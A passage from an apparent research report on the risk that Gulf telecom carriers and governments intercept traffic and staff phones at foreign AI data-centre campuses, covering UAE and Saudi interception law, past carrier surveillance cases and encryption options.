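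Articles 43 and 75 also make the state's work easier. Article 42 prohibits anyone from connecting telecom equipment to a network without the regulator's permission, but Article 43 lets government entities, defined to include the police and the state security forces, use such equipment without a permit. This removes one permit that direct access would otherwise need, though it doesn't entitle an agency to enter Etisalat's exchanges. Under Article 75, a carrier that reasonably suspects someone of using equipment for an illegal purpose can put that equipment under surveillance with the regulator's approval. The article doesn't require a judge's approval.

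The clearest published duty to help the security agencies is in *Regulatory Policy Voice Over Internet Protocol* (2009), a rule on internet phone calls from the UAE regulator, then called the TRA. Clause 6.3 requires licensed carriers to comply with "all requirements of the State", or of its agencies, on national security and on preventing or prosecuting crime. It sets no limit on what an agency may require and doesn't mention a warrant. Clause 6.2 lets the regulator, or a company it chooses, audit the security of a carrier's internet-calling network, and the carrier must let the auditors in.

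The policy covers only voice services. It doesn't apply to closed networks that serve one company or group and don't connect calls to the public network, so a tenant's internal phone system would be exempt. Its definition of internet telephony is so broad that, read literally, it might cover a customer who talks aloud to an AI model, although the regulator almost certainly meant phone services.

DLA Piper's *Telecommunications Laws of the World* (2022) reports that the UAE regulator objected in the past to certain internet services that agencies couldn't lawfully intercept. The regulator relaxed its position on internet calls somewhat after the Covid pandemic and published a list of companies that may offer limited calling services. It could apply this pressure without breaking encryption, because it could decide whether a service was allowed in the country and the carriers could block one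 that wasn't. An AI service that needs Emirati permission to operate is open to similar pressure, though encrypted business traffic is routine in the UAE and the regulator's objections concerned communication apps.

More detailed duties may be in the executive order (the implementing rules that the board issues with the Cabinet's approval) or in the carriers' licences, whose conditions the board sets under Article 32. The tbreak account of the renewed licences doesn't mention interception. The 2009 policy, the board's powers and the regulator's past objections suggest that Etisalat and du must be able to intercept a leased circuit. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because carriers almost everywhere have some duty of this kind.

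### Saudi Arabia

Article 32 of Saudi Arabia's 2022 telecom law bars anyone from accessing, listening to or recording calls and information on public telecom networks "except in the cases specified by the law", in the translation by the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers. The telecom law doesn't list those cases. Some are in the kingdom's criminal procedure law, which lets the head of the public prosecution order the surveillance of communications in a criminal investigation, for renewable periods of ten days. An intelligence agency that wanted to know what a foreign AI company was doing would probably not be investigating a crime, and the published telecom rules don't specify what authorization it would need.

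Article 32 protects only public networks. The law defines a private network as a limited one with no link to a public network, so a fibre Humain ran between two of its own buildings might fall outside the article. A circuit leased from stc would more likely count as part of stc's public network, but the law doesn't settle the question.

Other articles give the regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), access to carriers' information. Carriers must give it the data and documents it requires (Article 37) and keep users' information for a period it sets, counted from the last day of service (Article 23). Its inspectors can examine a carrier's systems and databases, take copies, and ask the security agencies for help (Article 25). The law presents these powers as supervision of the telecom market, and most of them probably are, but they also mean that records of a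 tenant's circuits could reach the government without an interception order.

The communications ministry's *Implementing Regulations of the Telecommunications and Information Technology Law* go further than the law itself. Under Article 3, the CST may ask a carrier to link its online systems or terminal devices to places, systems and devices that the CST names, in the form and for the periods it chooses. This is the closest that the published Saudi rules come to direct access. The article's wording doesn't limit the links to fault reports and network-status data, though it may be meant only for these, which the CST also collects from carriers and would want to receive automatically.

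Article 103 of the regulations obliges carriers to implement technical requirements on their networks and supply them to whichever entity the CST specifies. The article's examples are emergency text messages to the public, but the duty is broader. Article 58(3) prohibits carriers from collecting or disclosing a user's communications without consent, except where "relevant laws and instructions" permit it. Instructions are much easier to issue than laws and may never become public.

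Carriers must also obey the terms of their licences, which the CST's board sets for each category under Article 8 of the law. The claim that stc's licence contains an interception duty is again an inference. Article 13 of the regulations gives the CST further influence, because a carrier needs a certificate of no objection from it before substantially changing its senior management.

### Bahrain and Qatar

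Bahrain states the duty openly in Article 78 of its telecom law, which requires every licensed operator to provide, at its own expense, the equipment, systems and programs that give security agencies access to its network for national security. The regulator consulted on detailed rules in February 2009, according to the Bahrain Center for Human Rights (2009), a campaign group, and issued them that year as Resolution 8, the Lawful Access Regulation. The law's requirement of network access would cover direct access as well as the standard design. The law also exempts the defence forces' and security agencies' own networks, so the regulator has no authority over the systems at the agency's end of the connection.

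Bahrain's licence forms are public but contain little about interception. The *Individual Mobile Telecommunications License* from Bahrain's Telecommunications Regulatory Authority defines the term "Lawful Access Regulation" but doesn't use it in any of the duties it sets out. The regulation still binds the carrier, because a general clause makes the licence subject to the law and the regulator's rules. The carrier must not use equipment that can record, silently monitor or intrude into calls unless it complies with the law. The definition of "call" includes data that passes between two machines, so the rule would cover traffic between a customer's software and an AI model.

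A company that sells international connections needs a different licence, the Telecommunications Regulatory Authority's *Individual International Telecommunications Services License*, which requires it to operate at least one international gateway or router. Whatever the rule's purpose, it ensures that there is equipment where traffic entering and leaving the country can be copied.

The Bahraini forms show that a licence can bind a carrier to a full interception regime in one general sentence. If a news report on an Emirati or Saudi licence doesn't mention interception, that is therefore weak evidence that the duty is missing.

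Qatari law matters here because Ooredoo is involved in the FIG and SONIC routes. *Qatar*, by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, explains that Qatari law requires public operators to intercept communications in real time. Article 59 of the telecom law requires them to meet the security authorities' national security requirements. Traffic from an Emirati campus could fall under these rules if it passes through Ooredoo's equipment in Qatar.

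### What American and British carriers have to do

American tenants are used to carriers that can intercept communications. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires US carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate a target's communications and deliver them to the government. Regulators extended the law to broadband in 2005. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister can issue a notice requiring a telecom company to build and maintain an interception capability. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company normally has to keep it secret.

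Licences and contracts add to these statutes in the West too. Zawya's *Comparative overview of Telecommunications Regulations in US, UK and UAE* notes that regulators in all three countries gain rights from the terms of the licences they issue. It also cites the network security agreements that carriers sign with the US government.

The American statute, CALEA, contains some limits on capability that the published Gulf rules lack. It exempts equipment that serves private networks, so the design duty may not cover a leased circuit between two of a company's own sites, though a court can still order the carrier to help. A carrier has to decrypt only if it supplied the encryption and holds the key. A carrier employee must also take part in activating any interception inside the carrier's switching premises, which rules out direct access there.

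Courts and oversight account for most of the difference. In a US criminal investigation, a judge has to find probable cause before authorizing a wiretap, and the order lasts at most thirty days unless renewed. The courts publish yearly figures, and the target normally learns of the wiretap after it ends. In the UK, a minister issues an interception warrant and a judicial commissioner has to approve it. An independent commissioner inspects the agencies and reports every year, and people who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a tribunal.

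| Country | Duty on carriers to be able to intercept | Who approves an order | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In statute, with an exemption for private networks | A judge in criminal cases; a special court for much foreign intelligence | Yearly figures, court challenges, later notice to most criminal targets |
| United Kingdom | In secret notices under a public statute | A minister and a judicial commissioner | Yearly inspection reports and a tribunal |
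| UAE | Explicit for internet telephony, inferred for leased circuits | "Judicial authorities" for phone calls; unclear for other data | The telecom law provides for no independent inspector |
| Saudi Arabia | Inferred from the regulator's powers and licence terms | The head of public prosecution in criminal cases; unclear for intelligence | The telecom law provides for no independent inspector |

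This comparison makes the United States and Britain look too protective in one respect, because both give foreigners abroad less protection than their own residents. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies under procedures that a court approves once a year, without a separate order for each target. An Emirati ministry that sent its prompts to a data centre in Virginia would have reason to worry about this. A foreign tenant in Abu Dhabi is in a similar position but has less published law to rely on. A private carrier can take a government to court over an order, but Etisalat, acting for a foreign customer, would have to sue the state that is its majority shareholder.

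The US organisation Freedom House scores internet freedom from 0 to 100. Its 2024 edition gave the UAE 30, Saudi Arabia 25 and the United States 76. One question, worth up to 6 points, covers state surveillance, and another, also worth up to 6, covers monitoring by companies. The rest cover matters such as blocked websites and arrests for online posts. The scores are analysts' judgements about the privacy of ordinary internet users. They suggest that the two Gulf governments face few domestic checks, but they don't measure how likely it is that someone will copy the traffic on a tenant's leased circuit.

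### The staff's phones

The phones of the people who run a campus are much easier to intercept than a 400-gigabit circuit. The mobile network already has the copying software, the amount of data is tiny, and the carrier needs only a phone number to begin.

Ordinary calls and text messages are encrypted at most on the radio link, so the carrier can listen to or read them once they reach its network. When staff call or message through an app with end-to-end encryption, the carrier can see only that the phone is exchanging data with the app's servers. But the UAE's regulator limits internet calling, which gives staff there more reason to make ordinary phone calls.

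Login codes sent by text message are the most serious problem. If an administrator protects an account with a password and a texted code, an agency that has the password can try to log in, receive a copy of the code within seconds and use it before it expires. The administrator might notice a code they didn't request, but the carrier could also withhold the message. Once logged in, the agency has the administrator's access to the campus, and encryption on the fibre doesn't help because the system treats the agency as a legitimate user. Tenants can remove this risk with physical security keys or passkeys, which don't send a code over the carrier's network that the agency could intercept and use.

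Location is harder to hide, because a mobile network has to track roughly where each phone is to deliver calls, in a city perhaps to within a few hundred metres. An agency with these records could list the phones that spend every working day at the campus, which is close to a staff list, and then see where their owners live and whom they meet. It could also infer that something has probably broken or a new model is about to launch if a dozen of these phones arrive at the site at midnight.

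A foreign SIM card gives visiting engineers little protection. The Emirati or Saudi network they roam on still has their location and usually carries their text messages. Staff can leave their phones at home on sensitive occasions, but the carrier can also learn something from a phone that goes silent whenever its owner visits the campus.

### Would a data embassy protect the cable?

Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign data be stored in the kingdom under foreign law. The CST published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, and public consultation closed that May. The draft describes several kinds of hub. In the one closest to a data embassy, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use, under its own law and an agreement with Riyadh. In a "virtual hub", which would be more relevant to a commercial AI tenant, a cloud company could host customers' content under the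 law of a designated foreign country. The draft doesn't bind stc or the security agencies, and it gives tenants no protection until a royal decree turns it into law.

Even if the kingdom enacts the draft, the special legal status would cover only the data centre and the content stored in it. A foreign court's authority over the servers wouldn't extend to the Saudi carrier's network. A prompt that leaves the building enters the carrier's ducts and exchanges like any other traffic, and Article 32 of the telecom law would apply to it there, including the exception for cases the law specifies.

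The kingdom could extend the protection by treaty. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 obliges host states to permit and protect embassies' official communications and makes their official correspondence inviolable. A data embassy agreement could apply the same language to named circuits. Violations would still be difficult to detect, and real embassies encrypt their messages even though the convention protects them.

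A data embassy would be more useful against an order to the tenant itself. Encryption can keep the carrier from reading traffic on the circuit, but Saudi authorities could normally demand the keys from a company operating in the kingdom. If foreign law governed the hub and Saudi Arabia respected it, the tenant would have grounds to refuse.

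## Cases in which carriers or interception systems were turned against users

Gulf governments have wide legal powers over their carriers, but the statutes don't show how governments use those powers. The little public evidence consists of two disputes over BlackBerry phones in the UAE, an engineer's correspondence with a Saudi carrier, and signalling records from late 2019. In Greece and the United States, the danger came instead from intruders who got into the systems that carriers use for official wiretaps.

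### Etisalat's BlackBerry update of 2009

On 8 July 2009 Etisalat sent its BlackBerry customers what it called a performance patch. The phones' batteries began to run down, and experts blamed interception software in the update, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Etisalat's BlackBerry update intercepts communication, says RIM* (2009). AFP reported that Etisalat had offered the patch to 145,000 users. Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian company that made the BlackBerry, said it had neither developed nor authorised the software, which could give outsiders access to private information on the phone. RIM believed that SS8 Networks, an American maker of interception systems, had developed it, and released a tool to remove it.

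Daniel Hoffman of the mobile security company SMobile Systems concluded that the program was designed to intercept email and send the data to two addresses at Etisalat, according to ABA Journal's *BlackBerry Users in United Arab Emirates Installed Update Containing Spyware*. Etisalat denied this, and one of its vice presidents, Abdulla Hashim, said the patch helped phones switch between 2G and 3G networks, according to Telecom Africa's *Etisalat Denies BlackBerry Upgrade Was Spyware* (2009). RIM replied that it knew of no network problem that needed fixing. The technical evidence supports RIM's account, but it doesn't show whose email Etisalat read, if anyone's, or whether a state agency had asked for the software.

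BlackBerry encrypted business email between the phone and the employer's server, so Etisalat would have learned little by copying the traffic on its network, but a program on the phone could read each message before it was encrypted. Etisalat can't push software onto a tenant's AI servers in the same way, but carriers often supply and maintain the router at the customer's end of a leased line. If that router also encrypts the traffic, an update from the carrier could expose everything that passes through it.

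### The threat to suspend BlackBerry services

A year later the UAE pressured RIM directly. IEEE Spectrum's *Some Blackberry Services In UAE and Saudi Arabia To Be Cut* reports that RIM processed messages at its own operations centres, mainly in Canada, and that the UAE worried its courts couldn't make the company hand over data. In July 2010 the regulator complained that BlackBerry was the only device in the country that immediately sent its data abroad, under a foreign company's management. On 1 August it announced it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October (Gulf News' *A brief timeline of the popular Blackberry service in the UAE* gives the dates). The regulator said some of these services let people act "without any legal accountability", in a statement quoted in CPJ's *UAE to suspend BlackBerry functionality* (2010).

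RIM, a foreign company, faced a shutdown of its encrypted services in the UAE. The state news agency WAM (2010) reported that three days before the deadline, the regulator declared the services compliant and praised RIM's "positive engagement and collaboration". Neither side published the terms of their agreement. Index on Censorship's *UAE* (2010) reports that RIM refused to specify its concessions and that people suspected it had given the government some access to messages, but this remains a suspicion.

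The dispute with RIM is the closest Gulf precedent for an AI tenant, because the government was dealing with a large foreign technology company. OpenAI should have a stronger position than RIM did, since the UAE wants the campus and depends on American chips. But OpenAI's servers will be in Abu Dhabi, where they will be subject to local court orders, whereas RIM's were in Canada. If a similar dispute arose over an AI service, its users might learn only that the two sides had settled it.

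### Mobily and the encrypted apps

In March 2013 the Saudi regulator threatened to block WhatsApp, Skype and other apps that didn't comply with its rules, including its surveillance rules. It gave the carriers a deadline to find a solution or block the apps, according to Global Voices' *Saudi Mobile Company Seeks Privacy Advocate's Help to Spy on Clients* (2013). That spring Mobily, a carrier whose largest shareholder is Etisalat, contacted the American cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who had published tools for intercepting encrypted web traffic.

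Marlinspike (2013) asked Mobily questions for a week and then published some of the emails in *A Saudi Arabia Telecom's Surveillance Pitch*. According to Marlinspike, Mobily wanted to monitor and block Twitter, WhatsApp, Viber and Line on mobile phones. The Mobily manager in charge wrote that the requirements came from the "regulator". One design document discussed forcing a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, to issue certificates that Mobily could use for interception. It also discussed buying software flaws. Mobily later told Marlinspike that it already had a working prototype for WhatsApp. When Marlinspike declined the job, the contact replied that terrorists were misusing these apps in Saudi Arabia.

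A Mobily spokesman said the account was "not 100% accurate", according to The Register's *Marlinspike* (2013). That is a mild denial, and the regulator's public threat makes the emails more believable. The Saudi authorities blocked Viber calls that June and restricted WhatsApp calls from March 2015, according to Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia*.

The prototype is weak evidence of what Mobily could intercept today, because WhatsApp didn't yet have end-to-end encryption at the time. Mobily's response to the regulator is more relevant. When the regulator set a requirement, Mobily looked for ways around the encryption, even though blocking the apps would have been simpler. A company that connects a campus through Mobily or stc should expect its carrier to respond to the regulator similarly.

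### Tracking phones through roaming requests

In March 2020, The Guardian reported that Saudi Arabia appeared to be tracking its citizens' phones in the United States. The method used SS7, an old signalling system that lets phone networks find and connect customers who are roaming. The customer's home network requests the phone's location from the foreign network, which automatically returns the number of the cell tower serving it.

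*Finding You* (Miller and Parsons, 2023), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, states that the three largest Saudi carriers sent one American network 7.98 million location requests between October and December 2019, while 47,556 of their customers' phones were roaming on it. stc sent 4.7 million, Mobily 2.8 million and Zain 0.4 million. On 29 November, the carriers located each phone about every 11 minutes. The American network would normally have blocked such requests from a foreign carrier, but it let these through because the phones belonged to the Saudi carriers' own customers.

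Nobody has published an order from the Saudi government. CFR's *Tracking of Saudi Arabian citizens in the United States* (2020), an entry in a database of state cyber operations, blames the government outright, while TNW (2020) cautioned that the carriers might not have been complicit. Miller and Parsons think state sponsorship is likely but say the reason for such blanket tracking isn't entirely clear. In their data, all three carriers averaged more than 100 requests per phone over the three months, which supports state sponsorship because a fault at one company can't explain the pattern. The carriers don't seem to have offered another explanation.

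stc also connects Humain's campuses. A Humain engineer who takes a Saudi SIM card to a meeting in California may therefore remain visible to stc throughout the trip. The case doesn't show that stc can read, or has tried to read, a customer's leased circuit.

More recently, Gulf and other Middle Eastern carriers have been targets. In November 2024, someone used requests that appeared to come from several foreign operators to try to locate a company executive, a customer of a Middle Eastern carrier. In *Bad Connection*, Miller and Lange (2026) suspect a commercial surveillance company working for a state. They list 17 countries and territories whose operators' identities or equipment the trackers used, none of them in the Gulf.

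Before and during the first days of the Iran war in 2026, carriers in the region blocked a wave of requests for the locations of phones used by American personnel and contractors. *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (Financial Times, 2026) reports evidence linking at least some of the requests to an Iranian operator. A US official disputed that tracking had played a significant role in Iran's attacks. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE by name, so the people who work there depend on Etisalat and du to keep blocking such requests.

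### Vodafone Greece

The Greek case is the clearest example of outsiders taking over a carrier's interception equipment. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs it from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

Vodafone Greece used telephone exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson, which sold two programs for wiretapping. One ran inside the exchange and copied calls. The other let staff enter each court order and kept a list of them. An upgrade in early 2003 installed the first program even though Vodafone hadn't bought the second, so its exchanges could copy calls but the company had no system for recording who had authorised the copying.

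In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone installed rogue software in three exchanges, and later in a fourth. The software started wiretaps directly. Whenever a target made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy to a mobile phone the intruders controlled. The software stored the targets' numbers in a hidden part of the exchange's memory and removed itself from the list of running programs. The intruders could switch off the exchange's log by typing six spaces after a harmless command. They tapped about 100 phones, including those of the prime minister, several ministers and an employee of the US embassy.

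In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and by 4 March Ericsson had found the rogue code in stored copies of the exchange's memory. Vodafone's chief executive in Greece had the code removed four days later, later saying that the company "had to react immediately". The removal probably warned the intruders, who could then switch off their phones before anyone located them. During the investigation, Vodafone also destroyed its visitor books when their routine six-month retention period ended, and a server upgrade wiped access logs that the company hadn't backed up, contrary to its own policy. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, investigators still didn't know who was responsible or whether an employee had helped.

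The same attack would expose the calls and texts of the campus's staff, but not the traffic on a tenant's leased wavelength, which doesn't pass through a telephone exchange. The carrier might not notice for months, and if it handled the evidence as badly as Vodafone did, the tenant might never find out who had been listening.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state. It broke into at least nine US telecom and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted Donald Trump's phone during the 2024 election campaign, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). China has denied involvement. The group also broke into dozens of carriers in other countries and breached the systems that hold police wiretap requests at several American carriers, according to *FBI asks public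 for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025).

A senior FBI official said in December 2024 that the wiretap systems had attracted the most attention but were only one of several targets, and that the hackers' aims were much broader (Nextgov/FCW, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the group had taken customers' call records and intercepted private communications of some government personnel (Teiss, *FBI, CISA confirm China-linked cyber espionage targeting US telecoms, government*).

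In August 2025 CISA and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers, whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's, were working to keep long-term access to telecom and other networks. In February 2026 the FBI's Michael Machtinger described the group as a continuing broad threat to government and business, CyberScoop (2026) reported. Gallagher revealed in November that a report CISA commissioned in 2022 and kept from the public for four years had already found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks.

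A congressional investigation in 2026 examined a risk closer to the one Gulf tenants face. It found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, despite years of official efforts to remove them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One carrier's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though this doesn't prove that the carrier helped. The investigation does show that Washington treats foreign state ownership of a carrier as a security problem at home, even as American companies run AI systems in the Gulf that connect through state-owned carriers.

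For a campus, the lesson is mostly about the risk from third states. If an Emirati agency had ordered Etisalat to copy a tenant's traffic, a foreign intruder in the carrier's interception system could learn of the order and might be able to redirect the copied traffic. Even without such an order, the intruder would be able to identify the tenant's circuits from the carrier's ordinary records.

### The argument about built-in access

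Critics of interception systems had warned about this kind of abuse before the Greek case. IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry* repeats a columnist's earlier warning that "anything the good guys can do, the bad guys can do, too." An interception system has to be able to copy any customer's communications without the customer noticing. It acts on commands from anyone with the right login, whether that person is a police officer with a warrant, a bribed employee or a foreign spy. Someone who steals the login, or rewrites the software that checks it, can also secretly copy any customer's communications.

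*A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) cites two security researchers on the Greek case. Matt Blaze took it as evidence that interception interfaces invite abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed but stressed logging and procedure, both of which Vodafone had handled badly. The usual view is that carriers can keep the risk of such abuse small with good records and regular audits. With Ericsson's full system, an auditor could have compared active wiretaps with authorised ones and spotted any without an order. Because the rogue software hid its wiretaps from the exchange's own records, the auditor would also have needed data from a separate computer that the intruders couldn't alter.

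Salt Typhoon may be evidence of weak auditing more than of the limits of good auditing, which would make it a weaker objection than it looks. The hackers got into American carriers despite a detailed wiretap law, but that law covers what carriers must deliver more fully than how they must protect their networks. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the law also requires carriers to keep intruders out (EPIC 2025). The commission later withdrew the safeguards it had adopted after the attack. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would replace them with independent certification (DiMolfetta 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*), based on voluntary best practices written by a joint government and industry group (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

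Carriers and intruders can also reach users' data without the interception system, though both sides of this argument tend to focus on it. Etisalat's 2009 update ran on the phones themselves, and Salt Typhoon took call records as well as targeting wiretap systems. Even if a carrier removed its interception equipment, its engineers would still have the logins and keys they need to run the network.

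Audits also can't solve a tenant's main problem with the host state, which is that the government can order wiretaps. If it orders Etisalat to copy a tenant's circuit, the wiretap will match the order, and an audit that catches only unauthorised wiretaps will find nothing wrong. An independent inspector could at least question the order, but neither country's telecom law provides for one.

### How much this says about an AI campus

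No public case shows a Gulf carrier intercepting an AI tenant's circuits. This is weak reassurance, partly because the campuses are so new and partly because the known cases came to light in ways that a fibre tap might not. Etisalat's software drained batteries, the Greek intruders broke text messaging, Mobily wrote to someone who published the emails, and the Saudi location requests left records at an American carrier. If Etisalat copied a leased wavelength inside its own exchange, the tenant might notice nothing unusual.

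The Gulf cases are also old, and they all concern phones. The most recent one in which Gulf carriers were suspected dates from 2019. Most phone users can't inspect an update or choose how their network handles signalling, whereas a company such as OpenAI can encrypt its own links and employ people to look for intrusions. The Gulf governments also seem to have been interested mainly in what people wrote, whom they contacted and where they went. That interest extends naturally to users' conversations with an AI model. It's weaker evidence that the same governments would try to steal model weights, which would be a different kind of operation with much more serious diplomatic consequences.

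The risk to staff phones is well supported, because the Saudi records show carriers locating their own customers on a large scale. The BlackBerry dispute makes it plausible that a Gulf regulator would press a foreign AI company for access to users' data and that the settlement would stay secret. There is no precedent for tapping a leased circuit, so concern about it rests on the carrier's physical control of the fibre and the state's legal power over the carrier.

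An AI company that is a tenant could add to this record by publishing how many requests for user data it receives from the governments of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Large American technology companies already publish such figures for each government. The tenant's figures would leave out any order that went directly to the carrier.

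## What encryption removes, and what it depends on

A tenant can't stop Etisalat from copying the light in a fibre, but it can encrypt its traffic so that the copy is unreadable. Whether this works depends mostly on who holds the keys and where the encryption ends. Engineers can encrypt at the optical layer, in the Ethernet frame, in the IP packet or in the session between two programs. Encryption lower down hides more from the carrier but usually covers a shorter stretch of the route.

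### Four places to encrypt

At the optical layer, the transponder encrypts the whole data stream before the laser transmits it. Anyone who copies the light sees a signal that runs at the same rate whether the link is busy or idle, along with a few bytes that the network uses to monitor errors. The keys are held in the transponders at the two ends, which Etisalat usually owns when it sells a wavelength as a finished service. A tenant that leases dark fibre holds the keys itself. The encryption ends when the signal leaves the far transponder. That can happen inside the landing station at Fujairah if the land route and the sea cable use separate optical systems, unless the carriers pass the encrypted stream through intact.

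MACsec, the standard for encrypting Ethernet, runs in the ports of routers and switches and can keep up with a 400-gigabit link. It encrypts the contents of each frame, including the IP packet and its addresses, but leaves the hardware addresses of the two devices readable. Its designers meant it for neighbouring devices, each of which decrypts the frame and encrypts it again for the next link. If one of those devices is a switch in Etisalat's exchange, Etisalat has access to the unencrypted data there. The tenant can avoid this by leasing a circuit that carries its frames unchanged between its own routers.

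IPsec works between gateways, usually one at the edge of each site. The gateway encrypts an entire packet and puts it inside a new one, whose header shows only the addresses of the two gateways. Ordinary routers can forward the new packet, so IPsec traffic can cross several carriers and countries without any of them holding a key. The far gateway decrypts the original packet and sends it unencrypted onto the internal network behind it.

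TLS, which protected the pharmacist's question, runs in software on the two computers that communicate. It keeps data encrypted for more of the journey than the other methods do, often all the way to the program that uses it. The carrier can also see more with TLS than with the other methods, because the computers' own addresses stay readable.

| Layer | Who or what holds the keys | Where the data is in clear again | What the carrier still sees |
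|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Transponders, often the carrier's | Beyond the far transponder, possibly in the landing station | A lit wavelength, its speed and some monitoring bytes |
| Ethernet (MACsec) | Router or switch ports at each end of a stretch | Inside each device that ends a stretch | Hardware addresses, frame lengths and timing |
| IP (IPsec) | Gateways at the edge of each site | On the internal network behind the gateway | Gateway addresses, packet lengths and timing |
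| Session (TLS) | The two communicating computers | In the receiving program, or at a machine in front of it | The computers' addresses, often the server's name, lengths and timing |

A tenant can use several of these at once, and for valuable files it should.

### A checkpoint on its way to Virginia

Suppose a tenant copies a 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi to a data centre in Virginia over a 100-gigabit link. The storage server in Abu Dhabi opens a TLS session with a storage server in Virginia. The sending server splits the file into records of up to 16 kilobytes, encrypts each one with the session key and adds a 16-byte check value that lets the receiving server detect any tampering. The records fill about 8.6 billion packets, each carrying the addresses of both servers.

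At the edge of the campus, the tenant's gateway encrypts the whole of every packet, using a different key, and puts it in a new packet addressed to the gateway in Virginia. This adds roughly 55 bytes to each packet. With all the headers, the 12 terabytes grow to nearly 13 and take about 17 minutes to send.

A tap at the landing station records all of it. Each packet contains the addresses of the two gateways, a number that identifies the tunnel, a counter and about 1,450 bytes that look random. The counter rises by one with every packet, so someone whose recording has gaps can tell how many packets are missing. The recording doesn't show the storage servers' addresses or the server name in the TLS greeting. Nothing readable in it identifies the file as a checkpoint, though the size and timing could reveal that.

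Someone who also stole the IPsec keys could remove that layer of encryption, but TLS would still protect the file. In Virginia, the gateway removes the IPsec layer and the storage server removes the TLS layer, leaving the checkpoint unencrypted in the server's memory. The tenant could add a third layer by encrypting the file before sending it, so that only a particular machine in Virginia could decrypt it. The storage server and gateway in Abu Dhabi would then handle a file they couldn't read. The weights would still be unencrypted on the chips that produced the checkpoint.

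### Why a copy needs keys and an impostor needs a name

The two ends work out both keys in this example from numbers they exchange in the open, so neither key crosses the cable. This method is called key agreement. In the classic version, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a prime number *p* and a base *g*. One computer picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵃ divided by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵇ. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by *p* again. Both get the same remainder, that of *g*ᵃᵇ, which becomes the key.

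With *p* = 29 and *g* = 2, for example, a computer with the secret 5 sends 3, and one with the secret 8 sends 24. The first computes 24⁵, the second computes 3⁸, and both get a remainder of 7 after dividing by 29. An eavesdropper who has seen 29, 2, 3 and 24 could find the secrets by trying every possibility, because the numbers are so small. Real connections use numbers hundreds of digits long or, more often, points on an elliptic curve, and there is no known way for an ordinary computer to find those secrets in a useful time.

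Both computers delete their secrets after the session. This protects a recording of the session even if Emirati officials later make the tenant hand over the server's permanent key, because that key only proves the server's identity. Older versions of TLS allowed a method in which the permanent key could unlock every recorded session, but the current version dropped it.

An active attacker can get around key agreement by taking part in it. A carrier could intercept the first message from Abu Dhabi, agree on one key with the storage server there and another with the server in Virginia, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. Neither server could detect this from the key agreement alone. To prevent it, the Virginia server signs the exchange with its permanent private key and presents a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that the matching public key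 belongs to that server's name. The attacker therefore needs that private key or a false certificate that the Abu Dhabi server will accept. Browsers accept certificates from more than a hundred authorities and from other companies to which those authorities have delegated the power to issue them, and any of these can normally issue a certificate for any website.

### Etisalat's master key and DarkMatter's application

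Etisalat once had this power. Cybertrust, a certificate authority that later became part of the American carrier Verizon, gave it an authority certificate in December 2005. In August 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked Verizon in an open letter to consider revoking the certificate. EFF (2010) warned that Etisalat could use the certificate's private key to impersonate any website, including Google's and Microsoft's, and spy on users almost undetectably. The key might also have given Etisalat access to some corporate VPNs, the encrypted tunnels through which employees reach their company's network.

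The letter relied on Etisalat's BlackBerry update from the previous year and the regulator's threat to suspend BlackBerry services. EFF admitted it didn't know whether Etisalat would misuse the certificate. But the BlackBerry update had digital signatures that gave it access to sensitive parts of the phone, so Etisalat had already used one kind of trusted key for surveillance. Verizon declined to comment. The certificate was still valid in early 2013, and nobody seems to have reported a fake certificate issued under it.

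Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took a harder line with DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company. According to SecurityWeek, DarkMatter already issued certificates under QuoVadis, an authority that later joined DigiCert. In December 2017 DarkMatter asked Mozilla to trust four of its own root certificates directly, two of them named after the UAE. By then journalists had accused the company of hacking. In 2019 Reuters reported that a surveillance programme called Project Raven had moved to DarkMatter in 2016 and broken into iPhones around the world.

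In July 2019 Mozilla refused the application and blocked the certificates that DarkMatter already had. DarkMatter appealed and denied the allegations. It pointed out that it had passed two annual audits and entered its website certificates in public logs, and said that its certificate business was legally separate from its security business. Mozilla rejected the appeal in February 2020. *Top Level Module Committee Response to Dark Matter Root Inclusion Request Appeal* (Rescorla, 2020) sets out the decision, calling the audits "a floor, not a ceiling" and noting that the same man owned both businesses. Mozilla had no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but refused because the reports were credible and the harm to Firefox users would be serious if they were true.

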